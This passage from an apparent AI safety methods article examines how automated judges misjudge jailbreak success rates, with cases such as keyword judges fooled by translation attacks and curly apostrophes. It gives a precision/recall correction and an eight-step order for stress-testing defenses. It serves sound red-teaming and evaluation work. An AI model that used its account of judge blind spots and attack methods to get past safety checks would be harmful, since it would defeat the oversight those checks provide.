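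A judge can make an ineffective attack look almost perfect. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the answers back into English. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave the attack an ASR of 96.0% across three models, while the Qwen3 judge gave it 2.7%. They didn't validate the Qwen3 judge against human labels, but 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers examined had only translated the request back into English, which shows that the keyword judge was badly wrong.

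Judge errors can also make one model look safer than another. A rule-based judge gave Llama 3 an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.8% and Llama 3.1 an ASR of 40.8%, but a content judge put them at 17.2% and 18.4%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* traces part of the error to punctuation. The rule-based judge recognized refusals only if they used straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals, which used curly ones, as successes. Removing those 49 from the 102 recorded successes lowers Llama 3.1's ASR to 21.2%, which closes most of the gap. The judge also counted many confused answers as successes if they were long enough.

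The smaller gap is more believable, but the content judge has weaknesses too. Nobody had validated it against human labels, it scored only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it counted partly harmful answers as successes. Counting only fully harmful answers reverses the order of the two models, with 1.6% for Llama 3 and 0.4% for Llama 3.1, but these rates come from only four answers and one answer, respectively.

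An automated judge's errors can produce a statistically significant difference between models. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (*p* ≈ 0.38). Because the judge had made more mistakes on Claude's answers, a larger test set would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

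In a larger comparison of more than five million answers, Beyer and colleagues found that two popular judges differed by up to 25% on some attacks and 24% on some models. They also cite evidence that judges produce more false positives on RR models than on ordinary ones.

Gao recommends that researchers report a judge's precision and recall on answers labeled by people. These two numbers allow a rough correction:

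$$\text{true rate}\approx\text{measured ASR}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision removes false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds back the harmful answers the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects only for precision, so it can expose an exaggerated attack but not an exaggerated defense. With Gao's purpose-built classifier (precision 0.835, recall 0.974), a measured ASR of 10% would become 8.6%. With a judge that has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.06, the lowest recall Gao found, a measured ASR of 1% would become 15%.

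The correction works only if the labeled answers resemble those in the evaluation. Precision and recall can change with the model, the attack and the share of harmful answers, so an evaluator can't assume that figures from another paper apply. The formula is for single answers and would need adjusting for an ASR that counts the best of many attempts.

### An order for the tests

An evaluator who finds a low ASR can run the checks in the following order.

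1. Write down what the attacker may know, see, change and spend, and how many answers count per request. This excludes none of the four causes, but it shows readers where the threat model may be too narrow.
2. Check the measurement. Have people label about 100 answers from the defended model, including some that the judge passed as harmless. Report confidence intervals, and test harmless requests to see whether the model simply refuses more. This also excludes none of the four causes, but it keeps judge errors and blanket refusals from passing as robustness.
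3. Run the attack on the undefended model, then on a defended model with a planted trigger. If the attack reliably finds the trigger, weak search is a less likely explanation for its failures elsewhere. If it doesn't, improve the attack before going on.
4. Keep the loss fixed and compare the gradient search with one that uses only loss values. Average over any random choices, and replace any yes-or-no step with a smooth score. If none of these changes reaches a clearly lower loss, masked gradients are unlikely to be the cause. Success with an embedding attack supports this conclusion but can't establish it alone.
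5. Keep the search fixed and change the objective, for example by scoring sampled answers instead of rewarding a target phrase. If several well-designed objectives all fail, a badly chosen objective becomes an unlikely cause.
6. Increase the steps, restarts and attempts until the ASR stops rising, then repeat the test with a different kind of search. This gives stronger evidence against weak search than the planted trigger does, because it uses real harmful requests.
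7. Let attackers who know the defense rewrite the whole prompt and hold a conversation, and include skilled people among them. This is the only step that can exclude a narrow threat model, and it does so only for the kinds of attack that the evaluator allows.
8. Save each successful jailbreak as ordinary text and submit it again to the unmodified defense. This excludes none of the four causes, but it catches software errors that would make a sound defense look broken.
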